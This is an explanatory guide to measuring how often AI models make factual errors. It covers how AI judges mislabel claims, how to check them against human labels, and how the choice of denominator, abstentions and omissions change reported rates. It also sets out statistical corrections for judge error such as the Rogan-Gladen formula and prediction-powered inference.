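Adding the user's question and the assistant's full answer lowered the judges' scores, even though the prompt told them to use these only to work out what the claim meant. All four open models fell to between 0.33 and 0.37, while GPT-5.1 lost about six points and Sonnet 5 about one. One open model had labelled 54% of claims "supported" with the deciding passage as evidence, almost exactly the right share, but labelled 93% "supported" when the full answer was added. The open models apparently treated the assistant's answer as evidence for its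 own claims. Evaluators using a small judge should therefore replace words like "it" with what they refer to when extracting claims, and leave the answer out of the judge's input.

All six models were also 4 to 12 points less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supplementary claims, although chance could explain three of the gaps. Supplementary claims are more than twice as common, so an overall accuracy figure mostly reflects accuracy on these less important claims.

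### How judges go wrong

When a judge uses search, it often gets only a snippet of a page, and may label a claim unsupported because the snippet leaves out the relevant fact. If a search result showed only the first line of the library's notice, a judge could reject the correct claim about the opening days. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), replacing retrieved text with evidence chosen by annotators raised the accuracy of language models by 14 to 22 points.

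Better search doesn't help if the judge misuses the evidence it already has. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced 34 claims that their system had wrongly labelled "not enough information". The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It did not decide on 15 of these, and for the other 18 it reached a verdict that the system's safety rules then cancelled. For example, the judge concluded in its written reasoning that the evidence refuted the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, but it entered the verdict "supported". Because no passage backed that verdict, a safety rule changed it to "not enough information".

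A larger AI judge can label fewer claims correctly than a smaller one. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a small judge was right on 186 claims and one three times its size on only 156, because the larger model declined to decide far more often.

Judges also rely on what they learned in training when they should use the evidence. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced the reference answer with a different one. Judges often failed to follow the new reference when it conflicted with that training, but followed it almost perfectly when it matched. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026), judges often kept a firm verdict after researchers removed the supporting evidence. An evaluator can test for this by giving the judge a blank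 page or an altered notice and checking whether its labels change.

Small distortions are easy to miss in a long claim. In one dataset that Hobbs and Hinson used, each claim is a summary of a news article, several sentences long. Of the 57 unsupported summaries, the two decision models caught 21 and 19. The combined system caught 33, partly because it checked them one sentence at a time and could isolate a single wrong detail.

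Strict judges can label true claims false. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), one judge marked claims false if they rounded any number, until the researchers changed its instructions. A judge may also label a true but obscure claim "invented" because it can't find the fact, when the right label is "unverifiable". The instructions should include that label and explain when to use it.

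### Checking a judge against people

Before relying on a judge, an evaluator should compare its labels with human labels on claims from the conversations they want to score. Judges' accuracy varies so much between datasets that a benchmark result can't replace this check.

1. Run the judge on all the claims, then draw a random sample from each label it used, including "correct".
2. Have two people label the sample with the same evidence and rules, without seeing the judge's labels. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a check of this kind, in which the annotators also saw the items in different random orders. They still disagreed on 38 of 178, so the evaluator should settle such disputes before blaming the judge.
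3. Count how often each of the judge's labels matches each of the final human ones.

Suppose a judge has labelled 1,000 claims about the library. People check all 60 that it flagged, and 200 of the 940 that it passed.

| Judge's label | Claims | Checked | Really correct | Really distorted | Really invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 940 | 200 | 194 | 5 | 1 |
| Distorted | 35 | 35 | 12 | 21 | 2 |
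| Invented | 25 | 25 | 7 | 1 | 17 |

Overall agreement on the checked claims is 89%, but the judge's "distorted" label was right for only 21 of 35 claims (60%), and its "invented" label for only 17 of 25 (68%).

The evaluator also needs to estimate how many errors the judge missed. Only 200 of the 940 passed claims were checked, so each error found in that sample represents 4.7 among all the passed claims. The five distortions found there therefore represent about 23.5 missed distortions. This brings the total to about 45.5 distorted claims, of which the judge correctly labelled 21, or 46%. For invented claims, it correctly labelled 17 of about 23.7, or 72%. Without scaling up the sample, these percentages would be 78% and 85%, which would greatly overstate the judge's ability to identify errors.

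These estimates are still rough, because five errors in 200 could easily reflect a true share of about 1% to 6%. The judge may therefore have found between 30% and 70% of the distorted claims. Checking more of the claims it passed would narrow this range. An evaluator can also use the same table to correct the overall rate for the judge's known mistakes.

If the evaluator rewrites the instructions after seeing these results, the new version needs testing on a fresh sample, because it may fit the old one too closely. Sending some claims to the judge twice is also worthwhile. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated identical requests for 293 claims, 20 verdicts changed, despite settings meant to keep the output the same. The evaluator has to repeat the check whenever the provider updates the model.

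## Choosing the denominator

After labelling the claims, the evaluator counts the wrong ones and divides by a total. By the end of its third answer, the assistant has made eight different claims about the library. Three are right and four are wrong: the cost, the funding, the new children's wing, and the claim that most of the money went on it. The eighth, that the wing may have a café, is a guess that can't be confirmed or ruled out from the notice. The error rate for this conversation ranges from 36% to 100%, depending on which total the evaluator uses.

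| Total | Question it answers | Library conversation |
|---|---|---|
| All statements, including opinions and advice | How much of the text was wrong? | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Checkable claims | How often was a factual claim wrong? | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Claims with a verdict | How often was a claim wrong when the evidence could settle it? | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Answers | How often did an answer contain an error? | 3 of 3 (100%) |
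| Conversations | How often did a user meet an error at all? | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Questions | How often did the user get a wrong reply to a factual question? | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Relevant facts in the source | How much of the source did the assistant fail to pass on correctly? | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The two questions are how long the library was closed, which the assistant got right, and what the money paid for, which it got wrong. The five facts in the notice are the reopening date, the two-year closure, the cost, the main funder and the opening days.

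The first total is seldom useful, because an assistant can lower its error rate by adding phrases such as "Good news!" and "Definitely!" to its answers. In the conversations that students labelled for VISTA, including opinions and abstentions in the total would lower the error rate from 34.6% to 24.9%.

### Claims that the evidence can't settle

An evaluator can treat unverifiable claims in three ways. If *C* claims are correct, *W* are wrong and *U* are unverifiable, the rate is

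- *W* / (*C* + *W* + *U*) if unverifiable claims stay in the total but don't count as wrong,
- *W* / (*C* + *W*) if the evaluator drops them,
- (*W* + *U*) / (*C* + *W* + *U*) if they count as wrong.

The choice barely matters when *U* is small, but in two of the datasets from earlier sections it was very large.

| Claims | Kept in the total | Dropped | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library conversation | 50.0% | 57.1% | 62.5% |
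| FineDialFact (dialogue replies) | 9.7% | 20.3% | 61.9% |
| LLMpedia (its most obscure articles) | 1.0% | 1.8% | 44.0% |

Dropping unverifiable claims from the denominator gives an error rate that applies to all the claims only if the unverifiable ones are wrong as often as the rest. This is doubtful, because a claim is often unverifiable when its subject is obscure, and models are less accurate on obscure subjects. Dropping these claims also rewards vagueness, since an assistant can lower its error count by replacing a wrong date with a rumour nobody can check.

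Counting unsupported claims as wrong makes sense when the assistant was asked to report what a document says, because it should have kept to that document. It can give absurd results when the evidence is whatever a search happened to find. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) asked six models for biographies of the 183 people in the FActScore test, and a judge compared each claim with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The passages supported only 14.1% of the claims made by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, although ChatGPT had scored 58.3% in 2023, when people did the checking. Most of the claims that failed were unsupported rather than contradicted, most likely because the retrieved passages left out much of what the models wrote about.

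The gap can be large with legal questions too. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* tested eight systems, each of which pairs a search method (BM25 or E5) with a language model that writes the answer. On questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, E5 with GPT-5 had a claim-level error rate of 5.6% when unsupported claims counted as wrong, and 1.5% when only contradicted claims did. The contradiction-only figures need some caution, because on the other body of law in the test, a civil code in French, five of the eight systems have a higher rate when only contradictions count. That is impossible if both figures use the same labels, since the broader count includes every contradiction.

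A report can avoid choosing a denominator by giving all three counts, such as "three right, four wrong, one unverifiable". Readers can then calculate whichever rate they need.

### Pooling claims or averaging answers

Suppose an assistant writes one reply with 20 claims and another with two, and each reply contains one wrong claim. *Pooling* the claims gives two errors in 22, or 9.1%. *Averaging* the two replies' error rates, 5% and 50%, gives 27.5%.

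The pooled rate is the chance that a claim picked at random is wrong. The averaged rate is the average share of wrong claims per answer, so a claim in a short answer counts for more than one in a long answer. Pooling gives a lower rate than averaging when errors concentrate in short answers, and a higher rate when they concentrate in long ones.

The legal study's claim-level rates are averages of the rates for individual answers. Its counts show this, and it publishes a standard deviation with each rate. However, the study defines the rate as the share of wrong claims among all claims, which describes pooling the claims from all answers. The pooled rates below are calculated from the study's counts.

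| System and law | Claims per answer | Averaged | Pooled | Answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 and Llama 3.1 8B, civil code | 6.1 | 17.9% | 15.0% | 45.8% |
| BM25 and Mixtral, GDPR | 10.1 | 3.4% | 2.9% | 20.1% |
| BM25 and GPT-4, GDPR | 13.5 | 2.9% | 3.1% | 30.9% |
| E5 and GPT-5, GDPR | 9.5 | 5.6% | 6.9% | 36.2% |

In the two middle rows, GPT-4 is slightly more accurate than Mixtral on the averaged rate and slightly less accurate on the pooled one, but both differences are too small to mean much. GPT-4 is clearly worse on the answer-level rate, partly because its answers contain about a third more claims.

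Averaging also requires a decision about how to treat answers that contain no claims, such as "I don't know", because their error rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Scoring such an answer as 0% wrong lowers the average, while leaving it out means the average covers only the questions the assistant chose to answer. Pooling leaves these answers out automatically because they add no claims to the total.

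Average F1 can be lower than both average precision (the share of claims that are supported) and average recall (the share of relevant facts covered). For Llama 3.1 8B's biographies, Jafari and colleagues report average precision of 8.0%, average recall of 5.0% and average F1 of 4.0%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so for any one answer it lies between them. But an answer that scores well on one measure and zero on the other gets an F1 of zero, and such answers can bring the average F1 below both other averages.

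Pooling the claims from all answers suits a question about claims, such as how often a figure from the assistant is wrong. Averaging the rates for each answer is better if each user matters equally, since it stops a few very long answers from dominating the result.

### From wrong claims to wrong answers

OpenAI's 2025 chart of error rates on real ChatGPT conversations covers two versions of GPT-5 and two older models. It gives the share of claims that are wrong, the share of answers with a *major* error, and the number of correct claims per answer. The fourth column below, calculated from these figures, shows how many answers would contain an error if errors were scattered at random.

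| Model | Wrong claims | Correct claims per answer | Answers with any error, if errors were independent | Answers with a major error, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 29% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 48% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

If 12.7% of o3's claims are wrong, the 7.7 correct claims in an average answer are the remaining 87.3%, so an average answer has 7.7 / 0.873 = 8.8 claims. The chance that all of them are right is 0.873^8.8, or about 30%. About 70% of answers would then have at least one error, more than three times the published 22.0%.

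One reason for the gap is that errors tend to cluster. A hard question produces several at once, one invention leads to another, and a splitter may count one mistake as several claims. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested tools including ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM on questions about a set of documents. It found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers and reported that they tended to cluster.

The other reason is that only a "major" error makes an answer count as wrong. A slightly wrong date adds to the claim-level rate, but an answer with no other fault may not count as wrong.

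The "major" threshold probably matters more. o3 averages about 1.1 wrong claims per answer. If all of them fell in the 22% of answers with a major error, each of those answers would contain about five, which is conceivable. For GPT-5-thinking, the same calculation gives about seven wrong claims in each answer with a major error, but its answers average only about 7.5 claims. Unless the answers with major errors were much longer than average, many of the wrong claims must have been minor ones in other answers.

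The legal study has no such threshold, so it shows the effect of clustering alone. If errors were scattered rather than clustered, about 63% of answers from Llama 3.1 8B with BM25 on the civil code would contain at least one; the actual figure was 45.8%. For GPT-5 with E5 on the GDPR, the figures are about 49% and 36.2%. Clustering lowers both rates by about a quarter, though some of that reduction comes from differences in answer length. For o3, the total reduction is more than two thirds. Without any clustering, about one wrong claim in five would have to be major to produce o3's published rate.

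How much GPT-5-thinking improved on o3 also depends on the unit. Its share of wrong claims was about a third of o3's, and its share of answers with a major error was less than a quarter of o3's. Evaluators who count only major errors need to publish how they define "major", because changing the definition can change the rate as much as a better model might. The definition can also determine whether work gets any credit. In a legal test that Artificial Analysis runs, work that meets every other requirement scores zero if it contains a "material" hallucination.

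The share of answers with an error rises with answer length, even if the claims are just as accurate. On the GDPR questions, GPT-5 with BM25 and GPT-4 with E5 both had an error in 20.1% of answers. GPT-5 made 17.9 claims per answer and got 1.5% of them wrong (the averaged rate), while GPT-4 made 6.9 and got 3.0% wrong. Either would suit someone who wants to forward an answer without checking it, but someone who will check every claim gets far more correct information from GPT-5.

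The rate can rise further when it is counted per conversation. At 4.8% per answer, a conversation of ten answers would have a 39% chance of at least one major error if the errors were independent. If the errors all fell in the same few conversations, the figure could be as low as 4.8%. The true figure is probably between the two, since *HalluHard* found that errors recur from turn to turn. Evaluators therefore need to measure the conversation-level rate directly.

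OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test based on conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error. The new model answers again, and the card reports how often its answer contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. According to the card, GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and is much less likely to repeat the flagged ones.

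OpenAI warns that these rates should be much higher than those in ordinary use, because the test uses the conversations most likely to go wrong. The new rates also count any error rather than only major ones, so they aren't comparable with the 4.8% from 2025. The comparison between models is also biased if some of the flagged answers came from GPT-5.6 Sol, because the test would then include questions chosen because Sol failed them. A new model would look better on those questions even if it were equally accurate overall. The second measure has a very clear denominator, because each conversation contains one known error that the model either repeats or doesn't.

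### Asking the same question every day

An evaluator who asks each question several times has to decide whether to count answers or questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For the first phase, its staff labelled by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions on simple facts and contested topics such as voter ID.

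If a chatbot is asked the same question once a day for 70 days and gets it wrong once, its answer-level error rate is 1.4%, but the share of questions it ever got wrong is 100%. The answer-level rate suits someone who will ask only once. A fact-checker can use the share of questions ever answered wrongly, because thousands of people ask the same question and some of them will ask on the day the chatbot gets it wrong.

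The 22 questions remain a small sample of what people ask, however many answers the staff collect. Seventy correct answers about one voting rule are good evidence about that rule but very little evidence about others.

Full Fact scores answers on five criteria, which are factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Some chatbots presented rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, or gave an old figure as the current one. A claim-level check would catch these errors only if the splitter kept the place and date with each claim.

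### When the assistant declines to answer

When an assistant declines to answer, its answer-level error rate falls because the refusal counts as an answer without errors. An assistant that declined half its requests at random would halve this rate without becoming more accurate. Refusals don't affect the claim-level error rate, because they contain no claims about the subject.

This is easiest to see on tests of short questions with one right answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA. The last three rows of the table can be calculated from the first three.

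| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, of questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

The error rate over all questions measures how often a user who asks a question will get a false answer. The error rate over attempted questions shows how far they can trust an answer once they have one. GPT-5-thinking-mini does much worse on this second measure, since more than half of its answers were wrong. The last row measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer, which o4-mini almost always did.

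A model can score 0% on the first and last of these by declining every question, and on the middle one by answering a single easy question. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, has the opposite fault of rewarding guesses. o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI blames accuracy scoring for much of the problem. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, whereas "I don't know" never scores, so developers who want to top an accuracy ranking have a reason to build models that guess. OpenAI wants the main benchmarks to penalise confident errors more than admissions of doubt, and to give partial credit for expressing uncertainty appropriately.

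Artificial Analysis publishes the share in the last row as the "hallucination rate" for its AA-Omniscience test. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives enough detail to convert the rates for three models.

| Model | Right | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

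The accuracy for Opus 5.5 is calculated from its net score of 48, assuming this score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which fits the other two models. Opus 5.5 was wrong on about one question in six, though a reader who sees "50%" might conclude that half of what it says is false. It got about seven more questions in every hundred right than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 13 more wrong.

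In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra's accuracy was second only to Claude Fable 5.2's, so it must have answered more questions correctly than Opus 5.5. That means Astra was wrong on at most about 20% of the questions.

Dividing wrong answers by all the questions a model failed to answer correctly has a serious drawback, because the denominator shrinks as the model learns. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. If a later version correctly answers the 20 questions it used to decline but gets the same 20 wrong, its rate rises to 100%, even though users see the same number of false answers and 20 more correct ones.

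The rate is most useful for comparing models of similar accuracy. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of questions correctly, with rates of 64% and 81%. They were therefore wrong on about 39% and 49% of all questions, so Grok 4 does better whether wrong answers are divided by all questions or only by those not answered correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra while accuracy rose only modestly, so most of the fall must have come from guessing less.

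The net score handles guessing more sensibly than accuracy does. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and an abstention does neither, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Some uses call for a stricter threshold. A pharmacist would want the model to abstain well before its chance of being wrong reached 50%, so an evaluator could subtract several points for each error. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis leaves the net score out of its overall ranking of models and counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately, with twice as much weight on accuracy.

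None of these percentages estimates how often the models are wrong in everyday use. The current version of the test has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

### Facts that the answer leaves out

Except for the last total in the opening table, all the totals so far come from what the assistant wrote or what the user asked. To count omissions, the evaluator has to start from the facts in the source. Of the notice's five facts, the assistant's first answer conveys two correctly, distorts two and omits one, the two-year closure.

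The share of an answer's claims that are correct is its *precision*, and the share of relevant facts that it conveys is its *recall*. Both are 40% here, but precision is two of the answer's five claims, while recall is two of the five relevant facts. The invented wing lowers only precision, and the missing closure lowers only recall. A distorted claim lowers both, because the answer states something wrong and fails to convey the correct fact.

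An assistant can achieve high precision by making very few claims. The reply "The library reopens on 3 March" has a precision of 100% but a recall of 20%, and an assistant tuned only to avoid wrong claims would learn to write replies like that. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 help detect this by including the number of correct claims per answer. That number fell only slightly, from 7.7 for o3 to 7.2 for GPT-5-thinking, while the number of wrong claims per answer fell from about 1.1 to 0.3, so the newer model didn't get its lower error rate just by writing less.

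*F1@K*, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced along with SAFE, combines precision and recall without a list of facts. The evaluator picks a number *K* of correct claims that a good answer should contain. If an answer makes *T* claims and *S* of them are supported, precision is *S*/*T* and recall is *S*/*K*, up to a maximum of 1. The score is the harmonic mean of the two. As long as *S* is no larger than *K*, this simplifies to

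F1@K = 2*S* / (*T* + *K*).

| Reply | *K* = 2 | *K* = 3 | *K* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The library reopens on 3 March" | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| The assistant's first answer | 57% | 50% | 40% |

The better reply depends on *K*. The single sentence scores higher if two correct claims are enough, but the longer answer does if the user wanted all five facts, despite its three errors. Jafari and colleagues object that Wei and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims in answers from a group of models, so the target depends on how many claims those models tend to make rather than on what the user needs. F1@K also counts any supported claim towards the target, so an answer could reach *K* with minor details and miss the main point.

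Jafari and colleagues build a list of facts instead, in a procedure they call importance-aware recall.

1. Search for documents that bear on the user's question.
2. Have a model extract short facts from them, and merge duplicates.
3. Have a judge rate each fact from 1 to 5 for *relevance* (how directly it helps to answer the question) and for *salience* (how central it is to the subject).
4. Rescale each rating to run from 0 to 1 and add the two. The sum is the fact's importance. The evaluator can give one rating more weight than the other, and can drop facts below some cut-off.
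5. Have a judge decide whether the answer states or clearly implies each fact.
6. Divide the total importance of the facts covered by the total importance of all the facts.

For the library, suppose the date gets two ratings of 5, for an importance of 2. The opening days get two 4s (importance 1.5), the cost gets two 3s (1), and the funding and the closure get two 2s each (0.5 per fact). The total importance is 5.5. The first answer covers the date and the opening days, which make up 3.5 of that, so its weighted recall is 64%, compared with 40% when every fact counts equally.

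The fifth step can count a distorted claim as covering a reference fact. The judge must assume that the reference fact is true and decide only whether the answer implies it. "Paid for by the city council" arguably implies that the council paid for most of the work, so a judge could mark the funding as covered, while the judge that measures precision marks the same words as wrong. This problem doesn't arise for the cost, because £2.1 million doesn't imply £1.2 million.

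The researchers tested the six models on the biographies and on 200 prompts from each of two other sets, LongFact and LongForm. They conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. Their results support this for the biographies and for LongForm, where GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 33.4% and a recall of 7.2%. On LongFact, though, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. They found that models cover the few most important facts more reliably than the full list.

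Making more claims didn't improve recall much. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini about 38. Gemini's recall was slightly higher (44.4% against 42.6%), but its precision was ten points lower. Recall also depends on what the search finds. If the search misses the library's notice and returns an old page about the building, an answer that conveys the whole notice could score close to zero.

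Coding tests show that a model can make fewer false claims than others and still leave out important information. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) gives AI coding assistants 15 questions about software projects. Models hallucinated in 58.3% of answers on average. Four models hallucinated in fewer than half of their answers, but three of them had lower overall scores, mainly because they left information out. OpenAI's o3 was among the best performers overall, yet it hallucinated in ten of its 15 answers. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor on one coding test because it more often omitted key facts, which a count of wrong claims would not have shown.

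Rewarding coverage creates the opposite incentive, to write longer answers in the hope of covering more of the list. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, gives points for meeting criteria that doctors wrote, and longer answers have more chances to meet them. OpenAI therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. GPT-5.5 beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 58.4 to 55.6 before this adjustment and loses by 56.5 to 57.0 after it. The size of the penalty determines which model scores higher, and choosing it is as much a judgement about what readers want as choosing *K*.

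Deciding which facts are relevant takes similar judgement. The user wanted a short version of the notice to send to a friend, who probably doesn't care how long the library was closed. If the list leaves out the closure, the first answer conveys two of four facts and omits nothing. An evaluator should therefore write the list from the request and the source before reading any answers, to avoid dismissing a favourite assistant's omissions as irrelevant.

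## From labels to a reported rate

Suppose an AI judge flags 20% of an assistant's claims as wrong. The evaluator shouldn't publish that figure as it stands, because the judge makes mistakes and a different sample of conversations would have given a different result. The evaluator can correct for the judge's mistakes, then estimate how much the rate could vary by chance from one sample of conversations to another.

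### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of wrong claims it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of correct claims it passes. The evaluator estimates both from a *calibration set*, a sample of claims that people have also labelled.

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.80 and the specificity 0.90. The judge then flags 80% of the wrong claims and, by mistake, 10% of the correct ones:

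observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the judge flags 20% of claims, the corrected error rate is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70, or 14.3%. At that rate, 143 of 1,000 claims would be wrong. The judge would flag 114 of those and 86 of the 857 correct claims, a total of 200, which matches the observed 20%.

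Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They define sensitivity as the share of *correct* answers that the judge accepts, so a report has to make clear whether sensitivity refers to correct or incorrect answers.

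The judge in this example overstates the error rate if fewer than a third of the claims are wrong, and understates it if more are. Most assistants get well under a third of their claims wrong, so false alarms outnumber missed errors. The correction can be large. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model found signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 police incident logs. Adjusting for the mistakes that reviewers found in its labels reduced the estimate to 5.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.5%.

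A corrected rate is less certain than a raw one, because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Let *p* be the observed rate among *n* claims, *t* the corrected rate, *Se* and *Sp* the sensitivity and specificity, and *w* and *c* the numbers of wrong and correct claims in the calibration set. In this notation, Lee and colleagues' variance is

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *t*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*w* + (1 − *t*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*c*] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)².

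With 1,500 judged claims and a calibration set of 100 wrong and 100 correct ones, the estimate is 14.3% ± 7.9 points. Judging unlimited further claims would only narrow the margin to ±7.4. Having people check 400 correct claims instead of 100 would narrow it to ±4.9, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's specificity.

An alternative, *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), subtracts the judge's average overshoot. If the judge flags 40 of 200 randomly chosen claims and people find 28 of the 200 wrong, the judge overshoots by six points, so an error rate of 20% is corrected to 14%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI is more precise than the formula in large samples, provided the checked claims are a random part of the same data.

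Without that condition, PPI can give a badly wrong rate. Suppose the evaluator built the calibration set so that half its claims were wrong. The same judge would flag 45% of them, five points too few, so PPI would wrongly raise the 20% to 25%. The formula would still give 14.3%, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity hadn't changed. PPI therefore suits a calibration set drawn at random from the conversations under test, and the formula suits one with extra errors.

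As with the library judge, an uneven sample needs reweighting. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of 100 claims, 11 of which came from a disputed group that made up only 3.7% of all claims. Weighting all 100 equally would have overstated the share of missed errors about threefold.

### Correcting three labels

To correct the numbers of distorted and invented claims separately, the evaluator needs to know how often the judge gives each label to claims that are truly correct, distorted or invented. The table below gives these shares for the judge that labelled 1,000 library claims. People checked only a sample of the claims that the judge passed, so the shares use scaled-up counts for those claims.

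| True label | Judged correct | Judged distorted | Judged invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.0% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Distorted | 51.6% | 46.2% | 2.2% |
| Invented | 19.8% | 8.4% | 71.7% |

Suppose the judge labels another 1,000 claims from similar conversations, and finds 900 correct, 60 distorted and 40 invented. If the true numbers are *C*, *D* and *I*, each column of the table gives an equation:

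- 900 = 0.980*C* + 0.516*D* + 0.198*I*
- 60 = 0.013*C* + 0.462*D* + 0.084*I*
- 40 = 0.008*C* + 0.022*D* + 0.717*I*

Solving with unrounded shares gives about 858 correct, 98 distorted and 44 invented claims. The error rate rises from 10% to 14.2%, almost entirely because the judge misses half of the distorted claims.

The estimate of 98 is very uncertain. The judge may catch anywhere from 30% to 70% of distortions, so the true number could be from about 65 to 150. Lee and colleagues found similar uncertainty when they simulated a judge with six labels and 200 calibration items. The correction brought most counts closer to the truth, but the corrected counts varied two to five times as much between runs as the raw ones.

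If the judge treats two labels identically, the equations have no unique solution, and the evaluator should merge those labels. Some judges come close to this. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), GPT-4.1 checked company reports against accounting rules and answered "no" 47% of the time when the consensus label was "not applicable".

### When the correction fails

The formula divides by Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags correct claims as often as wrong ones. Dividing by a *J* of 0.1 makes any error in the observed rate ten times larger.

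The corrected rate can also be negative, which is impossible for a true rate. If the judge with a specificity of 0.90 flags only 8% of claims, the corrected rate is −2.9%. Software usually reports this as 0%, but a negative result only means that the specificity estimate was a little too low or that chance produced fewer false alarms than expected. This happens most often with accurate assistants, because nearly all their flagged claims are false alarms.

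Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an assistant that takes orders for a coffee chain. Its automatic quality check failed none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 separate defects. With a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, the formula gives 0/0. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the pass/fail verdict didn't use those notes. The evaluator therefore has to measure sensitivity on the output that goes into the published rate, and in the same unit. For example, the evaluator can't use the share of recurring defects that a judge catches to correct a rate per claim.

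A judge's accuracy on one kind of material may not apply to another. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared an automatic detector with human labels on 50 answers about finance. The detector missed 1.1% of overt hallucinations and 45.7% of implicit ones, although people also disagreed fairly often about the implicit ones. If an evaluator measured the detector's sensitivity only on overt errors and used it to correct the error rate, the corrected rate would still leave out nearly half of the implicit errors.

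A few labels from the material being assessed can be more useful than a larger set from elsewhere. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested 13 judges that give a probability instead of a label. Adjustments fitted on one task and applied to another made results worse in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for a simpler adjustment fitted on 16 labels from the new task. Each test had only 24 items, so individual results were noisy.

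Even changing the assistant can invalidate the judge's calibration. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's lead in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
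| Formula, one calibration for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

When the models shared one calibration, the better model came out 33 points behind, with an interval that made the result look certain. PPI++, a version of PPI that gives less weight to a poor judge, correctly put that model ahead but tripled its lead. With a judge this weak, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking the method that gives the most convenient answer.

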